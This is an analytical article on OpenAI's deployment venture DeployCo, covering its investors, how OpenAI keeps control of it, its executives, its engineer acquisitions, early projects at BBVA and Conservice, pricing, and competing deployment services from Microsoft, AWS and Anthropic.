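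It is unclear whether Thrive and Dragoneer invested. Thrive is missing from OpenAI's website and from the list in *BBVA’s Founding Partnership in the OpenAI Deployment Company*, a note by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb on the Spanish bank's investment. Advent's copy of the release also words DeployCo's mission differently from OpenAI's page, so there were at least two versions, and it is unclear which list is right. The Bloomberg report seems to predate the launch, so Dragoneer may have dropped out shortly before it. The report also named SoftBank Group, the Japanese technology investor, whereas OpenAI named SoftBank Corp., the group's telecoms business.

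Six of the 15 investors are buyout firms, so access to portfolio companies explains only part of the list. BBVA is a large bank that could become a customer itself. SoftBank Corp. sells phone and IT services to Japanese businesses and could introduce DeployCo to them. The venture investors are harder to explain, because they rarely control the companies they invest in, and young companies have few old systems to connect. These firms may have joined mainly for the return.

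The extra partners brought little extra money. In April, Quartz listed five outside investors (the four from March and Goanna) who would supply the whole $4 billion. By the launch there were 19, and the total was "more than $4 billion". Brookfield committed $500 million of this. If TPG, the lead investor, committed at least as much, the other 17 committed an average of roughly $180 million or less. OpenAI apparently could have raised the money from five firms, so it probably wanted the others for their customers and contacts, though the first five may instead have wanted smaller stakes.

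Some of the largest buyout firms stayed out. Axios named Carlyle, KKR and EQT, and asked whether they would partner with one of the AI companies or decide they were better off unaffiliated.

### How OpenAI keeps control

DeployCo is a limited liability company (LLC) registered in Delaware, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Quartz. The owners of a Delaware LLC can settle almost everything in a private contract called the operating agreement, including who votes on what, how they divide profits, who appoints the managers and when an owner can leave. They can also agree that the managers owe them no duty of loyalty, which the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation always owe. Everyone must still carry out the contract in good faith.

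An LLC therefore suits a deal with a guaranteed return, a cap and an exit after five years. But minority investors may have little protection beyond what they negotiated. The owners do not have to file the operating agreement with the state, which helps explain why few of DeployCo's terms are public.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI would hold super-voting shares, but Reuters could not confirm this, according to The Decoder. If the reported figures are right, OpenAI does not need them yet, because its stake of about 71% would win any ordinary vote even with one vote per share.

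The extra votes would matter if DeployCo later sold many more shares, for example to pay for acquisitions. The number of votes per share is not public, but if each of OpenAI's shares carried ten votes and everyone else's carried one, OpenAI would start with about 96% of the votes and keep a majority until its stake fell to around 9%.

The outside investors' power depends mostly on what they can veto. Buyers of preferred equity usually get a veto over a few decisions that could hurt them, such as changing the terms of their shares or issuing new shares that rank ahead of theirs. DeployCo's investors had good reason to insist on these vetoes, because their seniority would be worth much less if OpenAI could give other investors priority over them. It is unclear whether they got them. They probably cannot choose DeployCo's managers, prices or AI models against OpenAI's wishes.

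Reuters' sources expected TPG, Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield to have board seats. These would not give the firms control if OpenAI appoints most of the board, but their directors could see the venture's plans and spending and object before the board decides. OpenAI's announcement does not mention a board, so it is unclear whether the four firms got seats.

Some of their influence may come from separate contracts. Ropes & Gray, the law firm that advised Advent and Bain Capital on their investments, also jointly represented those two firms and Brookfield on "commercial agreements". The team for those agreements included specialists in intellectual property, finance and employment. That expertise would suit a contract about who owns the software that DeployCo's engineers build, but the law firm did not describe the terms.

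The commercial agreements probably also provide the promised influence over how portfolio companies use OpenAI's technology. If so, that influence would not depend on votes or board seats. TPG was not part of the group and may have negotiated its own agreement.

### Who runs DeployCo

Brad Lightcap took charge of the venture when he moved to special projects in April, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, took over most of his commercial duties, The Next Web reported in *Brad Lightcap is leaving OpenAI after eight years to start something new*. At the launch, Lightcap spoke for OpenAI in Bain & Company's press release and Dresser did so in Capgemini's. OpenAI's announcement does not say whether either of them would run DeployCo.

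On 11 August, Lightcap announced that he would leave OpenAI within weeks. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* that he was one of many executives to go that year. Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, had left in June. Fidji Simo, who in March had confirmed the plan for a deployment arm, had stepped down in early July. Two days after Lightcap's announcement, OpenAI (2026) named Dali Rajic as chief revenue officer to replace Dresser.

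Within about three months of the launch, OpenAI lost or replaced the main executives who had spoken publicly for the project. They all had other responsibilities, so the changes may have had nothing to do with DeployCo. But it is unclear who took over Lightcap's part in the project, and the turnover makes the written contracts more important to DeployCo's investors, who may have to leave their money in for five years.

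### What changed between March and May

Most of the terms that Reuters reported in March seem to have survived, except that many more investors joined.

| Term | Reports in March | Result in May | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Joint venture; Axios expected a majority-owned subsidiary of OpenAI | Company that OpenAI majority-owns and controls; reportedly a Delaware LLC with super-voting shares for OpenAI | OpenAI confirmed its majority and control; the rest comes from the press only |
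| Outside investors | Four buyout firms | 19 firms of several kinds | Changed; OpenAI confirmed the number |
| Money | About $4 billion | More than $4 billion | OpenAI confirmed the total, but not how much each partner supplied |
| Valuation | About $10 billion before the investment | $10 billion before the investment | Press only |
| Lead investor | TPG, with the other three as co-founding investors | TPG, with the other three as co-leads | OpenAI confirmed |
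| Board seats | One or more for each of the four firms | No details in the announcement | Unknown |
| Early access | Early use of OpenAI's business tools and newest models | No special access for investors in the announcement | Unknown |
| Guaranteed return | At least 17.5% | At least 17.5%, with a cap | Press only for the rate and cap; Brookfield confirmed that there is a guarantee |

The early access promised in March may have taken a different form. OpenAI said DeployCo's engineers would design systems with its future models in mind, so that the systems improve as those models arrive. This would help every DeployCo customer, including companies whose owners did not invest. If investors get nothing more, the promise would give their companies no advantage over other customers.

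### Why consultancies invested in a competitor

Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey already help companies install AI. In its partner directory, OpenAI describes McKinsey's work as finding valuable uses for AI, redesigning workflows, and building and deploying agents. OpenAI described DeployCo's work in almost the same terms.

Axios offered two explanations. The generous one was that the three firms would learn more about OpenAI's capabilities and plans, which they could share with clients. The cynical one was that OpenAI had somehow persuaded them to help pay for their own "disintermediation", meaning that customers would go straight to OpenAI without a consultancy in between.

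In their own statements, the consultancies naturally favour the generous explanation. Capgemini (2026) expected closer access to OpenAI's research and product development and a greater share of a growing market. It said DeployCo was intended to train and work with members of the Frontier Alliances, which would make DeployCo a source of business for Capgemini as well as a competitor.

Bain & Company (2026) said that its private equity clients and their portfolio companies have priority access to its joint projects with DeployCo. Bain also works with OpenAI on using AI in due diligence, the research that a buyout firm does before buying a company.

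Priority is valuable while engineers are scarce, and this arrangement could help buyout firms that did not invest in DeployCo. Bain & Company calls itself the market leader in consulting for private equity, and its statement does not limit priority to DeployCo's investors. A firm that refused to join could apparently gain priority by hiring the consultancy. Unless TPG and Brookfield have a similar promise in their private contracts, some of their companies might have to wait behind those of a firm that took no stake.

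McKinsey's account of its February alliance with OpenAI gives some support to the cynical explanation. McKinsey said forward-deployed teams from QuantumBlack, its AI unit, would create a "tight feedback loop" between customers' projects and OpenAI. In May, OpenAI said it expected the DeployCo partnership to help it learn which solutions work best and bring them to more organisations. A consultancy that works on a project with DeployCo could therefore be teaching it to do later projects without the consultancy.

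This is a danger for later years, because DeployCo is far too small to replace the consultancies now. Buying Tomoro was meant to give it about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, while Bain & Company has 19,000 employees. DeployCo also needs the consultancies to introduce it to their clients. OpenAI said its consulting and integration partners work with many thousands of businesses.

If DeployCo took work from the consultancies, their stakes would not make up for the loss. A consultancy with $10 billion in yearly revenue that invested $50 million on the reported terms would earn $8.75 million from the guarantee in the first year. If it lost 5% of its revenue to DeployCo, with a 15% profit margin on that revenue, it would lose $75 million in profit a year. The return cap would limit how far the stake could grow to cover that loss. The consultancies may not have the guarantee at all,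 since The Decoder described it as a promise to the private equity investors.

The investment makes more sense as a way to secure a close relationship with OpenAI. On 20 July, Bain & Company (2026) announced that it had joined the highest tier of OpenAI's partner network, which made their relationship closer, or at least more official. But the two had been partners since 2023, so Bain & Company did not need to own part of DeployCo to work with OpenAI.

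Capgemini also had to convince the stock market. It is the only listed IT-services company among the named investors, and such companies depend on selling their engineers' time, which AI agents might make less necessary. Capgemini held an investor day sixteen days after the launch, and the title of its *2026 Capital Markets Day* (2026) described the company as ready to capture "the full value" of AI agents. That is the opposite of Axios' cynical explanation, but Capgemini could hardly have told its shareholders anything else.

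Accenture and BCG belong to the Frontier Alliances but are not among DeployCo's named investors. They can still work with DeployCo, because OpenAI said it would cooperate with all of OpenAI's alliance partners. Staying out also has an advantage, because a stake in DeployCo could make a consultancy's advice on AI suppliers look less independent. This matters for Accenture, which belongs to Anthropic's partner network as well as OpenAI's. McKinsey does have a stake, which gives clients a reason to question its advice on whether to use Claude or OpenAI's models.

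## What DeployCo has done since its launch

By early August 2026, DeployCo had agreed to buy two engineering firms and had started work at a company owned by TPG, DeployCo's lead investor. It was still small, probably with engineers in the low hundreds.

### How a project runs

OpenAI said at the launch that a typical project begins by diagnosing where AI could help the customer most. DeployCo then works with the customer's leaders and operating teams to choose a few workflows (series of steps that staff repeat, such as approving an invoice). DeployCo's engineers design, build and test the new system inside the customer's organisation. They connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, software and controls so that staff can rely on the system in their daily work.

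Suppose a building-supplies wholesaler receives 2,000 orders a day by email, and clerks type them into its stock system. During the diagnosis, the engineers might find that most mistakes happen when customers use old product names. They could build an agent that reads each email, matches the products to the catalogue and drafts the order. Before anyone used it, they would run it on several thousand old orders and compare its drafts with what the clerks had entered. The controls might let the agent enter orders under $1,000 by itself and send larger ones to a clerk. Someone would have to keep checking a sample of its work, because products and customers change.

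Deciding where to use AI may matter more than building the systems, since companies in the experiment with 515 startups gained from knowing where to use it. But DeployCo has a conflict of interest when it advises on this, because it also sells the systems. An online order form might save the wholesaler most of the typing without any AI, and DeployCo has little reason to recommend one. The customer's managers help choose the workflows, which offers some protection if they know enough to object.

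Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's in-house programme, said a team usually has one to five forward-deployed engineers and works with a customer for months to years. His remarks appear in 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report from late July. Some teams only build a trial version, while others bring a system into full use. DeployCo's teams probably work in a similar way, because OpenAI is lending DeployCo some of its in-house engineers, and DeployCo's chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, used to lead more than 100 of them.

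According to a London job advert, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, OpenAI judges its in-house engineers by whether people use the system, whether the workflow measurably improves, and whether test results lead OpenAI to change its products and models. The last measure mainly benefits OpenAI, so an engineer may prefer an unusual problem to one that would save the customer more money.

DeployCo could be a better choice than OpenAI's in-house team for customers with ordinary problems. Jarvis told the newsletter Engineering Leadership that OpenAI wants to keep the in-house team relatively small and focused on what it can learn for products and research. DeployCo is supposed to grow and serve the customers who need help. OpenAI's researchers may learn very little from fixing a wholesaler's mistyped orders, even though the wholesaler's owner wants that kind of problem fixed.

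### Where the engineers came from

DeployCo's first large group of engineers was meant to come from the purchase of Tomoro, an AI consulting and engineering firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Tomoro had worked for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. OpenAI said the deal would give DeployCo experienced engineers "from day one", but it still needed regulatory approval, and OpenAI expected it to close only "in the coming months".

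By late July, 赵 was counting Tomoro's engineers as part of DeployCo, which suggests the deal had closed. The evidence is weak because 赵 also counted the engineers of Northslope, a second firm DeployCo had agreed to buy only a few weeks earlier.

On 8 July, OpenAI announced through Axios that DeployCo would acquire Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir (*OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*). OpenAI did not disclose the price, and this deal also needed regulatory approval.

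Axios wrote that the Northslope purchase expanded DeployCo's staff to "hundreds" of forward-deployed engineers. *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) states that Northslope alone would add hundreds. Axios is the better source because OpenAI gave it the story and Dina relied on Axios's report.

Engineering Leadership gave a headcount of about 200, apparently for DeployCo. If the figure is for DeployCo and includes both acquired firms, then Northslope, new hires and borrowed staff added only about 50 people to Tomoro's 150. Ode had a team of about 160 in August with much less funding.

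Two hundred people cannot serve many companies at once. If 150 of them worked in teams of three on six-month projects, DeployCo could run 50 projects at a time and finish 100 a year. At that rate, it would need 20 years to complete one project at each of the 2,000 businesses that its partners sponsor.

DeployCo can easily afford more people. At Fore's median salary of $188,000, 200 engineers would cost about $38 million a year, less than 1% of the initial $4 billion investment. Even with generous bonuses and overheads, most of the money would be left for hiring and further acquisitions.

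Buying a firm is faster than hiring 150 engineers one by one, and the engineers already know how to work together. They also bring customers, who may expect the engineers to keep working for them. If Tomoro's staff remain busy at Tesco and Virgin Atlantic, DeployCo will have fewer than 150 new engineers for its investors' companies. Some may also leave, since people with this experience can easily find another job.

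OpenAI's sales to businesses had more than doubled in a year by the autumn, so Dina went too far in concluding from the Northslope deal that selling models no longer pays. Axios argued more cautiously that winning customers on performance alone gets harder as the leading models become more alike. This would explain why OpenAI wants engineers even while its model sales are growing quickly.

### The credit-risk tool at BBVA

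The most detailed example of OpenAI's engineers' work comes from BBVA, a Spanish bank that also invested in DeployCo. A BBVA team had spent months building an AI application to analyse credit risk. An OpenAI engineer then showed the team a different way to build it, with some AI agents reviewing the work of others. The application's accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%, according to Fran Martínez López, BBVA's head of risk transformation.

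In a design like this, one agent might read a company's accounts and draft an assessment. A second could check every figure against the accounts, and a third could check whether the conclusion follows from the figures. If either finds a problem, the first agent has to try again. This works best when the reviewing agents have narrow tasks with clear answers. If they use the same model as the first agent, they may miss some of the same errors.

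If the figures are right, the tool's error rate fell by more than half, from over 40 wrong answers in every 100 to 20. But a bank still could not let it approve loans by itself. If analysts cannot tell which answers are wrong, they have to check all of them, and the tool may save little time.

The reviewing agents could help most by flagging which assessments to check. Suppose the tool produces 1,000 assessments, of which 200 are wrong, and the agents flag 300 as doubtful, including 180 of the wrong ones. Analysts who check only those 300 will miss 20 mistakes among the other 700, an error rate of about 3%. The overall accuracy of BBVA's tool does not show whether it works this well.

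赵 does not explain in the summary how the bank measured accuracy. The bank might have compared the tool's answers with those of its analysts, or counted how often the tool extracted the right figures from a document. It is unlikely to have measured whether borrowers repaid, because that can take years.

López's figures come from BBVA, which has a financial interest in DeployCo's success. But López also admitted that the bank's own team had struggled for months, so the account is probably honest. It still doesn't show how much of the gain came from the engineer. BBVA's team might have found a similar design eventually, and OpenAI may have released a better model in the meantime.

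The project also came from OpenAI's in-house programme, so it is not DeployCo's work. It is still relevant because Fournier came from that programme and DeployCo is borrowing its engineers.

López described the engineer's contribution mainly as advice from OpenAI on how to build this kind of system. One person who knows the right method can apparently save a team months of work, which is encouraging for customers. It is less so for a business that sells engineers' time, because once BBVA's staff have learned the method, they can use it on the next project themselves.

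### Conservice and the first customers

In late July, DeployCo was still selecting its first customers and planned to prioritize companies with a long-standing relationship with OpenAI, according to 赵. This favored companies such as BBVA. But a portfolio company that had never worked with OpenAI might have to wait, even if its owner had invested in DeployCo. In March, Reuters' sources had described the buyout firms' portfolio companies as central to the plan.

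On TPG's August earnings call, chief executive Jon Winkelried said DeployCo existed to remove obstacles to AI adoption at "large enterprises". Many portfolio companies are mid-sized, which is the market Ode chose. DeployCo may have shifted its focus somewhat away from its investors' portfolio companies, or it may have wanted well-known customers first.

At least one portfolio company got engineers early. Winkelried said DeployCo had begun working with TPG's Conservice to automate utility bill intake and exception handling, and to improve quality control with machine learning.

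An exception is a bill that the normal process cannot handle. For example, the account number may be missing, or the water charge may be five times last month's. A clerk then has to find out whether the meter was misread, a pipe is leaking or the supplier made a mistake. Agents could gather the earlier bills, suggest the most likely cause and draft a message to the supplier.

This is a promising use of AI because bills arrive in large numbers, old bills provide plenty of test cases, and a wrong amount is easier to detect than a bad lending decision. Conservice could measure, before and after the project, the cost of processing each bill, the share of bills that need a clerk, and the number of mistakes that reach customers.

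Winkelried gave none of these figures. He said the work was "resulting in greater growth and efficiency" and that DeployCo and TPG were already creating value in the portfolio. His remark is better read as a forecast, because DeployCo was less than three months old and he had just said that the project at Conservice had only begun.

BBVA and Conservice both have ties to DeployCo's investors, who chose to talk about them and had reason to pick successes. Tesco would be a more independent example, because it is a listed company with no buyout firm in control. However, it was Tomoro's customer before DeployCo existed, and in its announcement OpenAI described the kind of work Tomoro had done but gave no results. Failures are also harder to find than successes, because suppliers and customers gain little from publicising projects they abandoned.

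### Prices and the choice of model

OpenAI gave no prices when it launched DeployCo, but the pay of DeployCo's engineers gives a rough minimum. At the median advertised salary, three engineers would together earn about $282,000 in six months. DeployCo also has to cover managers, travel and engineers' pay between projects, so it would need to charge a good deal more to make a profit.

A fixed fee would be risky for DeployCo because its projects vary so much in length. If the six-month project took a year, the engineers' pay would double to $564,000 while the fee stayed the same. Charging by the month would move that risk to the customer and give DeployCo less reason to finish quickly. Payment by results, which Ode is trying to introduce, requires both sides to agree on what the project achieved.

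Like Anthropic with Ode, OpenAI could gain if DeployCo sold engineering cheaply and customers then spent heavily on OpenAI's models. But low fees would also reduce DeployCo's profits and probably its value, which could increase what OpenAI has to pay under its guarantee. The guarantee therefore gives OpenAI a reason not to underprice the work. It would not have that reason if DeployCo were a wholly owned service team.

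In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned connecting its own models to customers' systems, but not other companies' models. It did not say that customers must avoid competing models, and a large company would probably refuse such a condition. Still, an engineer from OpenAI's subsidiary is unlikely to suggest Claude, even for a task that Claude does better.

A customer can protect itself by keeping the tests. In the wholesaler example, the engineers compared the agent's work with several thousand old orders. If the wholesaler owns those test cases, it can run a competitor's model on them a year later to see whether switching is worthwhile. Without them, it would have to repeat much of the work or rely on a salesperson's claims. The right to keep the tests may be as valuable as a discount, and a buyout firm could negotiate it for all its companies at once.

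### Limits on growth

The shortage of engineers began before DeployCo existed. Job adverts for forward-deployed engineers rose by more than 800% in nine months of 2025, according to figures from the job site Indeed cited in *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026). The percentage makes the market look bigger than it was because the rise started from a low base, but the rise fits the shortage that TPG and Brookfield described.

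DeployCo may have to grow fast for the investors' stake to cover their guaranteed return. If that return compounds, DeployCo would have to be worth about $31.4 billion after five years. At a price of five times yearly revenue, which would be generous for a consultancy, it would need about $6.3 billion of revenue a year. If each engineer brought in $500,000 a year, DeployCo would need more than 12,000 engineers, roughly 60 times its apparent headcount.

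There is probably enough demand. Peter McGoohan, a partner at TPG, told The Wall Street Journal that the market for AI services would eventually be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. TPG has invested in DeployCo and may be too optimistic, but $6.3 billion would be only about 2% of a $300 billion market. Finding and training 12,000 good engineers in five years looks much harder than finding customers.

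The alternative is to earn more from each engineer, mainly by using the same software at several customers. *Platform Engineer*, another OpenAI job advert, describes an in-house team that already does this. Platform engineers join a customer project, help with its design and turn parts of it into components that other teams can use. The project team stays responsible for the customer's system.

Suppose engineers spend four months building a document checker for a bank and two months connecting it to the bank's databases. If platform engineers make the checker reusable, the next bank's project might take three months instead of six, with one month of work on the checker and two on the connections. DeployCo could then charge for the software as well as the time. This resembles Palantir's approach, which Northslope's founders presumably know well.

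The savings depend on how similar the customers are. A tool that checks loan documents might suit many banks but would do little for Conservice's utility bills, and someone still has to connect it to each customer's systems. DeployCo could improve its chances by concentrating on a few industries, but its investors own many kinds of business, so some of their companies would be left without much help.

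Customers may object to reuse as well. Axios noted that companies were worried about AI spending, security and their intellectual property. A bank that pays for a better way to judge loans would not want its competitors to get the same method soon afterward for less. DeployCo could charge the bank less in return for the right to reuse the general parts and let it keep anything specific to its lending, though the two would often be hard to separate.

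Even a well-built system can fail if managers do not change how people work. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told The Wall Street Journal that AI companies have the technical skills but lack direct access to boards and senior executives. He also doubted that they could give in-depth advice on reorganising a business. OpenAI replied that it regularly discusses AI strategy with boards.

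Chandrasekaran's objection is weakest when DeployCo's investors control the customer. TPG can introduce the engineers to Conservice's board and help its managers reorganise the work. At a company its investors don't control, DeployCo has to win the executives' trust itself or bring in a consultancy.

### The partner network and competing services

OpenAI has also started to pay other firms to do this work. Its new partner network has $150 million in funding and includes BCG, Bain & Company and Accenture. Vikas Taneja, who runs BCG's partnerships, said consultancies were best at helping customers with wider organisational problems. BCG has an interest in this view because it sells that help, but Gartner and TPG hold similar views.

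Philip Larson, who previously managed Google Cloud's partner programme, runs the network. He said it offers partners funding, incentives and training for every stage from finding a use for AI to putting it into operation (Haranas, 2026, *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud*). DeployCo's projects cover nearly the same stages. The $150 million is less than 4% of DeployCo's initial investment, but it could reach more customers because the partners already employ most of the people they need.

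Customers therefore have several ways to get help with OpenAI's models. Dali Rajic, the new chief revenue officer, probably has much of the influence over which ones OpenAI offers them. He has said he wants to reach more customers worldwide. He joined OpenAI after DeployCo's launch and has less reason to favour it than its original sponsors do.

The big technology companies are building similar services. In June, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (Liang, 2026) described Google as part of a race to hire these engineers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a $1 billion organisation that would place thousands of engineers with customers, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*. In early July, the Chinese news site that published 赵's article reported that Microsoft was committing $2.5 billion and 6,000 experts.

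| Service | Money announced | People |
|---|---|---|
| DeployCo (OpenAI) | More than $4 billion | Hundreds of engineers, according to Axios |
| Microsoft's deployment service | $2.5 billion | 6,000 experts |
| Ode (Anthropic) | $1.5 billion | About 160 in its engineering team in August |
| AWS's deployment organisation | $1 billion | Thousands of engineers planned |

DeployCo has the most money in the table but far fewer people than Microsoft. Microsoft's sum is about $417,000 per expert, and DeployCo's is about $20 million per person if it has 200 people. This comparison is rough because the sums may cover different periods and costs. Microsoft can move existing staff into the new service, while DeployCo has to hire its engineers, borrow them from OpenAI or buy the firms that employ them.

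The cloud companies also have a sales advantage. Many large businesses already keep their data with Microsoft, Amazon or Google, so their engineers have fewer systems to connect and can add their work to an existing contract. Microsoft and AWS both sell models from several developers, so their engineers have less reason to insist on one.

OpenAI can still profit when a cloud company wins the customer. It works with AWS and has a team in charge of its sales partnership with Google Cloud, according to Haranas. If AWS's engineers install an OpenAI model at a bank, OpenAI earns revenue from the model without supplying any engineers. DeployCo earns nothing, and neither do TPG, Brookfield and the other investors through their stakes. OpenAI could therefore succeed with business customers while DeployCo stays small. The guarantee would then matter far more to the investors than their share of DeployCo's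 profits.
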